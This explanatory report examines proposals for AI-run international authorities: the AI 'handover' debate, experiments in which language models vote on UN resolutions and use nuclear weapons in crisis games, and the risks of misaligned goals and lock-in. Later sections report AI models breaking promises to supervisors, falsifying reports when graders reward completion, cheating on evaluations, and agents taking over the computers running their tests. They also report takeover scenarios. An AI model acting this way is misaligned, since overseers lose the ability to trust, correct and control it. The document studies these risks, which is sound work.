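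Straus's forecast of rapid progress in AI looks less speculative than it did in 2025, but his prediction also requires one system to get far enough ahead to stop all the others. If several developers advance together, their systems might compete or bargain. Straus doubts that people could permanently program their preferences into a system that rewrites itself, so he hopes to persuade it that human variety is useful. He lists several arrangements, including a council of technologically enhanced people whose votes the AI would respect. He calls this federalism, because he thinks equal voting between people and a far more capable AI would be absurd. The AI would still decide whether to keep the arrangement, so the council would only advise it.

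### The handover dispute

In November 2026 a public argument broke out over whether people in the AI industry want a handover, meaning the deliberate transfer of society's main decisions from people to AI systems. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), which helped start the argument, describes a conversation between Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, and an unnamed employee of a large AI company. He told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preference, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it was better than everyone dying.

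Teslo opposes a handover and asks how most of humanity would consent to it. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. She has estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, according to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

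Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" that human primacy will end. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives only his own views, he describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. If an AI system runs a company better than people do, and human involvement only slows it down, competition will push people to step back. The ceasefire authority could face similar pressure. If A's army used AI to plan attacks within minutes, the authority's officials might feel they had to give up their two days of review.

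Executives at other companies had begun to speak against the idea. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. On November 22, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that he also thought avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course.

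On November 25 the news site Axios cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree that people will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Axios also cited a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic disputed the portrayal and said it trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

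Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit published in full. He called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said handing over governance would be a terrible idea. He thought more automation was often desirable in tasks that, unlike governing, involve work such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even there he wanted limits, especially on AI systems that build their successors without meaningful human supervision. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro.

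The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* pointed out that Amodei's post did not address some of his earlier remarks. In February he said that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to people. The February remark may be about tasks, which his distinction allows for. The 2024 remark was a forecast, and he could have expected that outcome without wanting it.

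Connor Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects instead that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, which nobody has voted on. Amodei has said that a group of elected governments might eventually oversee the technology together, but Obsolete's objection would apply even if he were entirely sincere.

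Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He doubted that the "god in a box" sort of language in a 2023 company slide had gone through full corporate approval. Mowshowitz opposes handover himself, but wrote in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He thinks every known alternative would be unstable or worse once superintelligence exists, so he concludes that developers should not build it.

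Others have suggested ways of keeping control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, would use well-behaved AI systems to monitor and stay ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz replies that this needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In the satirical post *We Did Warn You*, therandomarchivist doubts that China would join such an agreement or that companies would keep to it in private. Parekh (2026), another newsletter writer, expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, rather than one or two AIs to be in charge.

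Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but the ceasefire authority shows how easily a task can become governing. Working out where a shell came from is a technical task, though if the answer automatically freezes $2 billion, the same calculation becomes an act of government.

### Better outcomes without consent

Amodei's main argument is about legitimacy, meaning the right to rule rather than the ability to rule well. For thousands of years, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions. He doubts that autocracy delivers them, but thinks people should reject it even if it does, because they should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

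Richard Arneson argued in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, so democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. His view would favour an AI authority if it would save more lives and protect rights better. David Estlund replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing the right answer does not by itself give an expert the right to command people who could reasonably refuse to accept that expertise.

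Joseph Raz took a position between these in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and later work. He thought an authority is normally legitimate if people follow their own reasons better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. A and B both have reason to keep the peace, and neither can judge shellfire impartially, so they might do better by accepting an AI system's findings. But Raz added that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. These could include whether refugees may return to a border village, or which language its school should use.

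Another objection comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a perfectly good despot would leave people passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs they could not change. An AI authority that always got the border right could have this effect on diplomats and voters. They would also become worse at noticing if it ever went wrong.

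Much of the conflict disappears if A and B agree to the authority in a treaty. They can knowingly accept automatic sanctions if the treaty lists the violations and penalties, much as national legislatures accepted the Montreal Protocol's adjustments in advance. But they cannot give informed consent to a mandate that the system sets for itself, because nobody knows what it will choose to regulate. Consent would also mean little if the victor forced the treaty on a defeated country, or if a dictator signed it for people who had no say.

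Amodei's principle is hard to apply without exception. If an AI authority were certain to prevent a nuclear war that would otherwise kill a billion people, refusing it would deprive those people of their self-determination as well as their lives. Tännsjö defends a temporary global despotism on similar grounds. In practice, nobody could be certain that the authority would prevent the war, and Caplan's worry about exaggerated dangers would also apply.

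Better outcomes also justify an authority only as long as they continue. People would need independent evidence of its results and the power to remove it if those results got worse. Good results could justify a year of automatic sanctions after a war while A and B trained new officials, but not Klaatu's robots, which would keep their power however badly they used it.

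## How AI models decide when given votes and crises

If only good results can justify an AI authority, people need evidence of how AI models make decisions. Researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to vote on UN resolutions, lead countries through nuclear crises and share scarce resources. These experiments cover parts of an international body's work, but none gave a model power over real governments.

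### Votes on 5,555 resolutions

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full texts of 5,555 non-unanimous resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. Chupilkin instructed each model to judge the substance, not to assume that it represented any country, and to answer only "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

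The table shows how often each model supported the resolutions overall, and how often it supported the 2,104 that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) voted for.

| Model | Developer's country | Support, all resolutions | Support, the 2,104 that the United States opposed | Closest permanent member since 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia |
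| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia |
| DeepSeek's chat model | China | 37.8% | 36.1% | France |

A body that adopted whatever its model supported would have passed about 5,400 of these resolutions with GPT-5 and about 2,100 with DeepSeek. Choosing the model would be a political decision, much like choosing a voting threshold. Knowing where a model came from would not help much in predicting its positions, because all four models, including the three built by American companies, took positions further from those of the United States than from those of any other permanent member.

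Chupilkin measures agreement in two ways. The simpler one, the S-score, counts support as 1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1:

S = 1 − (sum of the squared differences) / (4 × number of votes)

Suppose a model and a country vote on two resolutions:

- Both support the first, so the difference is 0 and its square is 0.
- The model supports the second and the country opposes it, so the difference is 2 and its square is 4.

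The score is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. If the country had abstained on the second resolution, the score would be 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

A model can get a high S-score with a country just by supporting every resolution. China supported 84.8 percent of the resolutions in its record, so a model that always answered "support" would score at least 0.848 with China, and 0.962 if China had abstained on the rest. GPT-5's average score with China since 2001 is 0.893, which is within that range and so is no evidence that it shares China's outlook.

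The other measure, shown in the table's last column, places countries and models along a line, giving more weight to resolutions that divide countries clearly. GPT-5 is 0.248 standard deviations from Russia and 2.411 from the United States. But Chupilkin cautions that a model may vote as Russia does without sharing its reasons. All four models supported a 2024 resolution on preventing an arms race in space, which passed by 128 votes to 50. The resolution calls for verifiable agreements, which sounds unobjectionable, but it also welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia. A model that responds mainly to the general principle will support the resolution, while a government may vote against it because of the draft treaty.

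A model can agree with adopted resolutions without being neutral. Sponsors wrote these resolutions to win a majority, and the sample contains none that the Assembly rejected, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have rejected bad proposals. A model that approved 97 percent of resolutions would hardly seem neutral to those the resolutions criticized. Chupilkin also collected only one answer per resolution, in English and without reasons, so the same model might vote differently if asked again.

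*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different skill, predicting what governments will do. Its benchmark, UNBench, uses Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. Models had to pick a draft resolution's co-sponsor, vote as a given country would, forecast whether the draft would pass and write the country's speech. GPT-4o did best on the votes, scoring 0.823 on a scale that gives little credit for always guessing "in favour". It scored 0.677 on whether drafts would pass. Only 16 of the 17,430 votes were against, so UNBench is a weak test of predicting vetoes. Such forecasts might help diplomats word a resolution, but predicting a vote is different from judging whether the resolution deserves to pass.

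### Leading a country through a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public statement of intent and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

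| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | One, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Two, both after an accident worsened its choice |

Most of this nuclear use was tactical, meaning smaller weapons against military targets. Eight of the thirty available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. After nuclear threats and strikes, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

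The scenarios gave the models strong reasons not to back down. In some, the models were told that backing down would lose them their allies, and in others that their government might fall. Deadlines also seem to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Real sanctions procedures also have deadlines, such as the thirty-day countdown that restored UN sanctions on Iran, so an institution using a model would need to test it with and without them.

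Each of Payne's models led one side, whereas an international authority is supposed to stand between the sides. The results are therefore more relevant to the governments that such an authority would face than to the authority itself. If those governments took advice from similar models, threats of punishment might deter them less than the simple deterrence formula implies.

The accidents in Payne's games are a better argument for an authority. At least one occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the other side could not tell it from a deliberate attack. The players had no neutral source to consult, while the ceasefire authority's sensors and witnesses might have shown that a drunken gunner fired the shell.

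### Advising nine nuclear states

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested more models on shorter problems in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios on escalation, arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. In each scenario, the model chose an action from a fixed list to recommend to a named country. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

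In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers.

Both experiments found that models readily threaten nuclear force, but models used it far more often in one than in the other. This is partly because a game gives a model many chances to use it. Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of games of that length. GPT-5.2, which was in both experiments, used them in 64 percent of its games. The rest of the gap probably comes from pressures within the game, where a model could be losing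 territory to an opponent that had already threatened it. A model may therefore look much safer when asked a single question about a crisis than it would be in a long one.

The options offered also affect the models' answers. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control in about 70 percent of their answers. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions and added "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as most real negotiators do. On escalation questions, only 19 percent of answers rejected the listed options.

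The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models.

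Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser should take them into account. The models often did this, for example by citing China's no-first-use policy. The same habit would be a problem for an impartial authority. These results suggest that countries A and B should not assume their system would pass the name-swapping test.

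The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. An institution could reduce the randomness, but it would then get one of those answers every time without knowing whether it was a good one. Consistency does not imply caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

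### Sharing a fishery or a power supply

None of the experiments discussed here put a model in charge of cutting pollution. The closest ones put several models, or several copies of the same model, in the position of countries that share a resource.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five AI agents fish the same lake for up to twelve rounds. The fish they leave double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents can together catch 50 fish each round without depleting the lake. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, or 35 for all five. An agent that falls short and has no savings left drops out for good.

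In two-thirds of the games, the agents could also make laws. They discussed proposals, wrote them as short computer programs and tested them on a copy of the game. A law became binding if a majority voted for it. Laws could set catch limits, fine or exile agents, or move money between them. Rehm used eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each five times.

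| Conditions | Groups that lasted with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Plenty of fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty of fish, with laws | 75% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
| Too few fish, with laws | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, with laws and one agent able to pass them alone | 15% |
| Too few fish, with laws and time to reason | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, with laws and a starting fund of 100 | 27.5% |

The benefit of laws when fish were plentiful is uncertain, because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The failure when fish were scarce is much clearer. The lake's capacity fell to 56, which allowed a catch of 28, enough to feed four agents. The agents often proposed exiling someone so that the rest could live, then voted the proposal down.

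The starting fund could have covered the missing 7 fish a round for fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasted. With the fund, agents almost stopped proposing exile, and ten of the forty groups survived with all five members. Most groups still failed, because the agents had to pass a law to share out the money and keep their catches low enough. This result supports the case for giving an environmental body funds as well as powers, but suggests that funds are not enough.

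The ballot's description of a law affected the vote more than what the law did. Rehm varied when one exile law would take effect. When the summary of its effects named the agent who would be exiled at once, voters approved the law 8 percent of the time. They approved it 55 percent of the time when the exile would happen in a later crisis and the summary did not mention it. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Whoever writes the summaries for such voters could therefore decide many of the votes.

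*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that had no laws and could not communicate. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 played households that drew electricity from a shared reserve, each instructed to keep its own supply going. They preserved the reserve as long as it could refill fast enough to meet their needs. When their needs exceeded that refill rate by 20 percent, they overdrew the reserve and had less electricity later. The researchers calculated that even a selfish household would have held back if it cared enough about its own future supply, so the copies behaved as though they were impatient.

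Prompting can change this. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tells agents to work out what they share with others before acting. In one example, five agents with a lake of 100 tons of fish took 10 tons each, for a total of 50, exactly what the lake could replace. But the lake had plenty for everyone, so the example doesn't test how agents act when fish are scarce.

All these agents acted for themselves, as governments do. Their overuse of a resource is therefore a reason to doubt that AI systems would end free riding if they replaced diplomats but each still worked for its own country. It does not show that an AI regulator would let others overuse a resource.

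### Giving the right answer every time

An authority that issues hundreds of findings needs a model that is right nearly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to eighteen models, including several from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

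The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the average fell to 86 percent. Mistakes in reading images made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text, which matters for an authority that relies on drone footage.

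The exam is harder for the models than ordinary work because it consists of questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the previous six months. But even a model that is right 97 percent of the time has only a 54 percent chance of getting twenty findings in a row right, if its errors are independent.

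Interpreting satellite images is closer to the work of an environmental inspector. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on 226 questions about changes in land, asking each question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions (85 percent) and right once or twice on 13. It was wrong every time on the other 20, so repeating a question would not expose those errors, though a different model might catch some of them. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, was right all three times on only 42 questions, so a body that chose a cheaper model could lose most of its reliability.

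### Newer models and real institutions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models than those tested in the voting, crisis and resource-sharing experiments. The experiments used OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude 4 and 4.5. By late November 2026, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2. The percentages describe the older models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for the new ones.

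More intelligent models do not necessarily have better judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what its user wanted. He also thought it was good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward, a sign of misalignment. This is one reviewer's judgement, but such failures would matter in a ceasefire authority, which would depend heavily on its model understanding what the treaty's drafters meant.

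Experiments like these can give an institution good reasons to reject a model. A model whose findings change when it gets the same question again, or when two countries' names are swapped, is not ready for the power to freeze assets. Passing would prove much less, because in the experiments nobody bribed a witness or faked the sound of gunfire, and no government spent months looking for inputs that would mislead the model. The models also worked without the officials, lawyers and appeals that an institution would add, which might catch a model's mistakes or merely approve them.

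The experiments also offer little comparison with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to their scenarios, though they cite an earlier simulated war between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A more useful test would take a few hundred ceasefire incidents in which investigators later established who fired, add some forged evidence, and give the same material to an AI system and a panel of experienced monitors. It would then count how often each blamed the wrong side.

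## Wrong goals and irreversible mistakes in an AI-run authority

An AI system could correctly identify who fired every shell and still do great harm if it had the wrong goal, even if a treaty had openly put it in charge. People might specify the goal badly, or the system might learn a different goal in training. Either mistake would be far worse if nobody could correct it later.

### A thermostat for the planet

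Solar geoengineering shows how hard it is to choose a goal, even when a machine can pursue that goal very well. Aircraft would release particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to reflect a little sunlight and cool the earth. Volcanoes sometimes do this too. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, which cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10 billion to $20 billion a year at full scale. It puts the cost of tackling climate change by conventional means at around $1 trillion a year.

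No government runs such a programme, but climate researchers already let an algorithm run one in simulations. Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, used this method to compare starting in 2035 with starting in 2045. The algorithm works in a loop:

1. The researchers set targets for the average global temperature, the temperature difference between the two hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles.
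2. For a year, the simulation injects sulphur dioxide at an altitude of about 21.5 kilometres, at 15° and 30° on each side of the equator.
3. At the end of the year, the algorithm compares the temperatures with the targets.
4. It sets a new injection rate for each latitude, and the next year begins.

A simpler version with invented figures shows how the correction works. Suppose there is only one target, and the algorithm follows this rule, in millions of tonnes:

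next year's injection = this year's injection + 5 × (temperature − target)

If the world injected 10 million tonnes this year and is 1.7°C warmer than before industrialisation, against a target of 1.5°C, next year's injection is 10 + 5 × 0.2, or 11 million tonnes. If the world gets too cold, the algorithm cuts the injections. It works without an exact figure for how much each tonne cools the planet, because it keeps correcting its errors. The researchers' algorithm injects at several latitudes so it can also correct imbalances, for example by injecting more in the north if the north is too warm.

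Brody and colleagues accidentally showed the weakness of this method. They meant to set a target of 1.5°C of warming in the simulations that start in 2045, but set it at 1.37°C instead. The algorithm cooled the simulated planet towards the wrong target, so the temperature readings matched that target and could not have exposed the error. The researchers compensated by blending results from other runs. An authority with real aircraft would have cooled the whole planet by an extra 0.13°C and could not have rerun the decade.

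### What a temperature target leaves out

The algorithm can pursue almost any target. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) simulates the same kind of feedback control with targets of 0.5°C, 1.0°C and 1.5°C of warming. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) separates the inner loop, which meets a target, from the outer problem of choosing one, and suggests that the choice could consider how much effort the control requires. That might identify a target that is easy to maintain, but it would not settle how to weigh the interests of an island that is losing land to the sea against those of a cold country that would welcome some warming.

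Suppose five countries would prefer warming of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0°C. If each can release cooling particles on its own, the planet ends up at 0.8°C, because the other four cannot easily remove them. Hartzmark and Shue call this the "free-driver" problem, a term from the economist Martin Weitzman, because one country sets the temperature for everyone, whereas a free rider leaves the work to others. If the five countries vote and each prefers targets closer to its own, 1.5°C can beat any alternative. If an algorithm instead minimises total economic loss, the richest countries have the most influence, because they have the most money to lose. The algorithm would pursue any of these targets equally well.

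The loop also measures only temperature. In the simulations by Brody and colleagues, global average rainfall rose without geoengineering but fell below its 2015–2035 level with it. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that geoengineering could worsen changes in rainfall in some regions, and that scientists are uncertain which ones. Because the climate varies naturally, scientists might need decades to detect even the effect on temperature with confidence. A farmer whose rains failed therefore could not establish whether the authority was to blame.

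Adding rainfall to the targets would help only a little. Four injection rates can generally meet no more than four independent targets, so somebody would still have to decide whose rainfall to count among the UN's 193 members.

The loop also assumes that the injections continue. The particles last one to two years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that the particles hide an "ecological debt". In their simplified climate model, warming without geoengineering depends on S, the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million:

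warming = 2.3 × log₂(S / 280)

If carbon dioxide reached 560 parts per million, twice the level before industrialisation, warming would be 2.3°C. An authority that used aerosol injections to hold warming at 1.5°C would then be masking 0.8°C, or about 1.5°C at 700 parts per million. If the injections stopped, the Royal Society expects the climate to return close to its unmasked state within one to two decades, too fast for many ecosystems to adapt.

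Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 percent chance each year that a running geoengineering programme stops for good, or about 39 percent over a century. They still find, under a range of assumptions, that people are better off with geoengineering. The result reverses if a stop is very likely and would do substantial damage even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

An off switch is therefore a poor safeguard against a thermostat with the wrong target. People who discovered the mistake would have to keep the injections going while they replaced the system. Ending the programme safely, by letting 1.5°C of hidden warming return at 0.05°C a year, would take thirty years even if carbon dioxide rose no further. They would also need pilots and engineers who could do the work without the system, and the authority might not have any after decades of relying on AI.

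### Goals that a system learns in training

People can read a written temperature target and argue about it. The goals of a modern AI model are harder to inspect, because developers do not write most of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims at a high score will behave identically to one that aims at the intended result.

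*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these models apart. The researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and would fail the task if it kept the promise.

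The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a second test, where a model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, the late version was also much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. An inspection agency would have good reason to worry about that result.

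The experiment was limited to one older model, tested mainly on coding, and the trend was weak or uncertain in some tasks. Safety training might have reduced the effect. But Højmark and colleagues also describe models that recognised such a setup as a test. One sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. A government that tested a model before giving it authority might see the same good behaviour and not learn the reason for it.

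Newer models also cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluator METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In the most serious case so far, the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, as Paul Christiano recounted in lectures that November.

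Christiano, a researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the incident resembled an attempted AI takeover in most respects, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take full control. He sees a high risk of an actual takeover within three years, and a roughly 50% chance if developers built AI as fast as they could. He admits that no quantitative model supports these numbers. His view of the remedies has more evidence behind it, since models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

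### An authority without rivals

People can often correct a misaligned AI system in an ordinary company because customers leave, competitors publish unfavorable comparisons, and a court or regulator may step in. International bodies also check one another to some extent. The EU's judges, for example, annulled the EU's freeze on Yassin Abdullah Kadi's assets, which the UN Security Council had required. A single world authority with its own enforcement would have no rivals to check it in these ways.

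Suppose any AI system has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. If ten regional bodies use systems that different developers built independently, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one is faulty, compared with 5 percent for a single world authority. If the regions have equal populations, the average share of people living under a faulty system is 5 percent either way. But if one of the ten bodies issues strange findings, people can compare it with the other nine, and those nine can refuse to cooperate with it. If the single authority's system is faulty, everyone is affected and nobody has a working system for comparison. Ten bodies that all license the same model would lose most of this advantage.

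Competition has its own dangers, however. Two authorities that pursued different temperature targets would work against each other, and rival peace forces might fight. A single body would avoid these conflicts, but without competitors its mistakes would be hard to correct.

A monopoly also gives a score-seeking system more ways to get its score. Suppose governments judge the ceasefire authority by how few violations it records. It could improve its score by deterring violations or by classifying more shelling as accidental. If it also runs all the sensors on the border, governments have no separate count to check against. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model seeking reward is least reliable where oversight is missing, flawed or without leverage, and that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the reward process. An authority that controlled the world's forces would be unusually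 well placed to do that.

### How AI could preserve a founding constitution

Lock-in means that institutions or values become practically impossible to change for a very long time. The general objection that a world government could become tyrannical already includes the fear that it might last. AI adds a specific way this could happen, because it could remove the institution's need for human cooperation.

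Governments have often fallen because they needed people's cooperation. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces assembled by the government did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse point out that even dictators rely on supporters who can abandon them. An automated army, police force and civil service would remove this restraint. Human officials also retire, and their successors often want something different, whereas a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

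Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the argument in more detail in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Computers can store a detailed statement of goals, correct copying errors and keep backups in many places, so the text need never degrade. AI systems able to do all the work that people do could run the institution, and could consult or restore earlier versions of themselves if their interpretation of the goals began to drift. If the institution began with the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, no outside force could overthrow it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

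This argument holds only if AI can replace people in every important job, developers know how to make it reliably follow a given set of goals, and the founders gain overwhelming power. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways the founders might gain that power. One country or coalition could outgrow all the others, or the major powers could agree to a stronger world government to manage very rapid technological change. A catastrophe could strengthen the motive for such an agreement.

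An AI-run authority could make a mistake permanent even if its founders were not tyrants. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI "treaty bots" could help two countries that do not trust each other by enforcing an agreement between them. But the bots could keep enforcing the agreement after both countries regret it.

The UN Charter shows what people lose if nobody can reinterpret a founding text. An AI system ordered to preserve the strictest original reading would have counted every abstention by a permanent member as a veto, although the Security Council's members chose not to. It would also have kept treating Germany and Japan as "enemy states".

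### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control of an authority without a founding moment or a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose leverage over institutions, which then have less reason to give them what they want.

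States that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of important groups, so they have less need to listen to the public. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread between institutions, as companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. A government that kept people in every important role could fall behind one that did not.

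The geoengineering authority could go through such a process over several decades. In the table, each transfer has a good reason behind it.

| What passes to AI | The reason at the time | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Setting each year's injections | A committee keeps missing the target | Practice in setting them |
| Flying the aircraft and reading the sensors | It is cheaper, and no pilots die | The ability to refuse an order or take over the work |
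| Judging claims for lost harvests | Claimants have been waiting for years | An independent account of the harm |
| Collecting a levy directly from automated companies | Governments keep falling behind on their dues | The power to withhold money |
| Adjusting the target | Governments have been deadlocked for a decade | The choice of how warm the planet should be |

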